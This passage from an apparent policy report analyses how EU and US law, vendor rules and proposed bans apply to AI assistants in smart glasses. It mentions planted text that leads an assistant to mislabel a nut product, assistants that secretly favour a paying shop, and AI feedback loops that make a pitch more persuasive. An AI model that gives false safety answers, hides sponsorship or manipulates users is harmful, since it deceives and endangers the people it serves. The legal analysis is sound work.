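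Prosecutors can charge the wearer with fraud without settling this question. The ban matters more for the supplier, since authorities can act against a harmful system before anyone loses money. A product sold for tricking strangers would be an obvious target. According to the guidelines, makers of general assistants must take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse.

The false nut label could kill someone, but the outsider who planted the text neither supplies nor operates the assistant, and the provider didn't intend the false answer. The guidelines disregard harm from outside causes that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. They also suggest that accidental false answers may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. Researchers have documented prompt injection so widely that a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable. Even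 so, the assistant looks more like an unsafe product than a manipulative one, and EU product safety law requires consumer products to be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act this year, and the changes took effect on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They delay the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027 (AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The disclosure duties kept their August start date (COBALT, *Digital omnibus on AI*), but older systems that have to mark their output get a short extension (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The newest bans concern sexual images (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

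| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about AI, emotion recognition and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2, 2026 for new systems, December 2, 2026 for older ones |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
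| High-risk rules, which cover other emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |

The disclosure duties offer little protection in the three examples. Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, but the fraudster's assistant interacts with the fraudster, and the victim hears only a human voice. Any machine-readable mark on a suggestion is lost when the wearer says it aloud. The kettle buyer knows that the assistant is an AI, but not that a shop is paying for the recommendation.

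The rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or eye movements. The ban applies only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. A recruiter who used glasses to detect whether a candidate seemed nervous would probably break it, because the guidelines count hiring as part of the workplace. A salesman could use the same feature on a customer, but would have to tell them.

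The guidelines allow a call centre to track customers' anger but not its employees'. They treat concluding that a smiling person is happy as emotion recognition, but not detecting the smile or inferring a mood from written text. A provider could therefore build an influence loop around what the wearer types and buys without triggering these rules.

In one of the guidelines' examples, which is close to Rosenberg's loop, an advertiser secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The European Commission calls this manipulation, but the ban would still apply only if the requirement of significant harm were met.

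### People whom the glasses film or identify

The target of a SEAR-style attack also has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, such as sharing a photo with one friend. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, interprets this exemption narrowly. Under the board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), a wearer who uses the glasses for work is responsible for complying with the GDPR. The salesman at the trade fair would therefore have to tell the buyer that he was collecting information about her.

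The provider may also be legally responsible for processing images of other people when its AI analyses a camera image to answer a question. The EDPB adds that the provider should not depend on wearers to inform those people. The board also wants clear recording signals, such as bright lights or sounds, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. The board's statement is not binding.

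The law limits face recognition more strictly. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify someone without explicit consent or another specific justification. The AI Act also bans using AI to build face-recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet. The ban could affect the kind of face-search service the two students used with Meta's glasses. It wouldn't stop a fraudster from collecting photos of one chosen person, because the guidelines treat that as targeted scraping, which the ban doesn't cover.

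*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that European regulators and campaigners are now using these rules to challenge smart glasses. After examining six models of glasses, the Dutch data protection authority recommended on November 19 that people hold off buying camera glasses with AI for everyday use. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, and a ruling is expected by December 24. In Germany, a federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public could break privacy law.

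EU governments support changes to the GDPR that are not yet law but could make it easier to train AI on such recordings. People could still object, but Soares explains that companies could sometimes continue anyway.

### The United States

American fraud law applies regardless of the device used. Federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through false claims if they use electronic communication across state lines. SEAR's follow-up email or phone call could meet that condition, and prosecutors can bring a case even if the scheme fails. Lying about a shared university just to make a friend isn't fraud under this law, because the liar isn't trying to obtain money or property.

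The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Hiding the kettle shop's fee could be deceptive, particularly if the assistant claimed to be looking for the best deal. As in EU consumer law, the buyer doesn't need to have lost much money.

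The nut label is more complicated because the law that applies depends on the method. A federal law against product tampering covers falsifying a label with reckless disregard for others' lives, which fits a false sticker on the packet. If the outsider uses hostile code to change a virtual label, prosecutors could use computer crime law. Text on a sheet of paper near the packet changes neither the product nor the software, so it may not fit either law well. Causing the injury could still be a crime in itself.

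State laws protect some people from identification and recording. Illinois requires written consent before a private party collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue over violations. But the trade-fair salesman read the buyer's name from her badge, so a face-scan law would not help her. California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Federal law generally allows a participant to record a conversation unless the purpose is to commit a crime.

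According to Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, Louisiana went further in 2026 with a law that requires people wearing smart glasses to tell the other person in a direct conversation when they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions. Transcription matters here because SEAR turns the target's speech into text. A wearer who followed the law would reveal the transcription, but not that the glasses were also suggesting what to say.

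Other states have focused on recording signals. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required prominent signals on wearable devices from 2028. He argued that it was too broad and could cover smartwatches. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible signals and stop devices from using biometric data to identify anyone other than their users.

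Two Democratic U.S. senators opened an inquiry into whether Meta captures sensitive images through its glasses without consent and uses them to train AI (Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). All these measures concern recording or identification, and none would require an assistant to disclose who pays for its recommendations.

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that lawmakers should use existing laws against misuse and pass a general federal privacy law instead of singling out the glasses. The fraudster example supports that view, since fraud is the same crime with or without an assistant. But existing law can punish a hidden fee only if someone has a way to discover it. Fraud victims at least find out that their money is gone, while someone who overpays for a kettle may never suspect a fee.

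### What makers and venues forbid

Meta's rules concern the camera more than the assistant. Wearers can't switch off the recording light, and Sataua reports that Meta removes advertisements and Marketplace listings for services that disable it. These rules make secret filming harder, but a fraudster who only needs to hear the assistant through the glasses doesn't have to save a photo or video.

Google restricts live face recognition on its glasses. Meta removed the code for NameTag, an unreleased face recognition feature, from its companion app on June 5, a day after WIRED reported on it, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta had told WIRED that it had not made a final decision about the feature, so the removal doesn't rule out a later release.

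Venues can ban smart glasses. The G7 data protection authorities' *Compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026) mentions restrictions in exam rooms and courtrooms. Such bans suit places where any outside help is cheating and staff can check what people are wearing. They would be much harder to enforce at a trade fair, where the glasses also translate for visitors and help people with poor sight.

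### What Rosenberg would add

Rosenberg proposes rules aimed at manipulation itself:

- Ban live feedback loops in which an AI adjusts its behaviour to become more persuasive.
- Stop providers from storing data on where wearers go and what they do.
- Limit emotional profiling, and tell people when a device monitors their emotions or bodies.
- Make virtual promotions look different from real things, for example by making them glow.
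- Make virtual spokespeople look different from real staff, and require them to announce promotions and name the sponsor.
- Ban AI characters that copy the user's own face, voice, gestures or way of speaking.

Rosenberg bases these proposals on predicted harms and hasn't tested whether they would work. The storage limit would make it harder for a company to learn over months which tactics work on someone. It wouldn't stop an AI from adjusting its tactics within a single conversation, and it could prevent an assistant from remembering things the wearer wants it to remember.

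Making virtual products look different from real ones would help wearers who might otherwise confuse the two. But the Vision Pro and e-book experiments suggest that a promotion can sway people even when they recognise it as one. Disclosure is still worthwhile because it gives people a fair chance to discount the advice, even if many don't.

The ban on copying is easiest to defend for faces, since a sales assistant has no obvious need to look like its customer. It is harder to defend for speech. Rosenberg accepts that matching someone's rhythm or gestures could help a tutor or personal assistant build rapport. He wants strict regulation of such mirroring in one part of his chapter, but calls for a ban on copying gestures and speech patterns in the conclusion. A complete ban could prevent an assistant from slowing down for someone who speaks slowly.

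### Can a ban separate help from manipulation?

Rosenberg's proposed ban on feedback loops has a similar problem. A good maths tutor tries an explanation, sees that the student looks confused and tries another, which is the same cycle of influence, detection and adjustment. Limiting the ban to "persuasion" doesn't fully solve this, because a tutor may also need to persuade a discouraged student to keep going.

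A better definition would consider whose goal the system is pursuing and which of the user's reactions it uses. An AI could adapt freely to the user in pursuit of a goal they chose, such as learning algebra. If it was pursuing someone else's goal, such as a sale, it would have to disclose that and could respond only to what the user deliberately told it, not to their pupils, heartbeat or glances.

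| System | Reaction it uses | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| A maths tutor the student chose | The student looks confused | Yes |
| A shop's openly identified sales agent | The shopper says the kettle is too expensive | Yes |
| The same sales agent | The shopper's pupils widen | No |
| An assistant with an undisclosed fee from the shop | Anything the shopper says or does | No |

This definition fits much of the European Commission's distinction between persuasion and manipulation. The Commission's guidelines accept even subliminal techniques in a language-learning system if users understand them and freely agree. This rule would cover the kettle because, unlike the AI Act's ban, it would not require significant harm.

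A human salesperson could still read a customer's face, because people do this in every conversation and one salesperson can't remember and compare the reactions of millions of customers. But the rule should apply when an AI reads the customer's face and tells a salesperson through AR glasses when to push harder. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee say what the AI tells them to.

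Apps with mixed goals would be harder to judge, such as a tutoring app that teaches well but also sells a premium plan. The app could use a student's confused expression to improve the lesson, but not to time a sales pitch, because agreeing to be taught shouldn't count as agreeing to the pitch.

Regulators could enforce such a rule by inspecting the system's instructions, its training goals and the provider's payments from sponsors. To reveal a bias that no individual wearer could see, they could also make the same shopping requests with and without a sponsor and compare the recommendations, much as the e-book researchers compared their chatbots.

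Even a well-written ban on feedback loops would miss persuasion that doesn't need live sensing, like that of the e-book chatbots. A company could also study millions of past sales and give its assistant a fixed script that works on most people. On current evidence, undisclosed sponsorship is therefore a more urgent target than body sensors.

A legal duty for assistants to act in the user's interest, which EPIC notes they lack today, would address it more directly. The kettle assistant would have to mention the $36 offer unless it had a good reason not to, such as doubts about the seller. Courts would have to decide which reasons were good enough when the more expensive shop also paid the provider.
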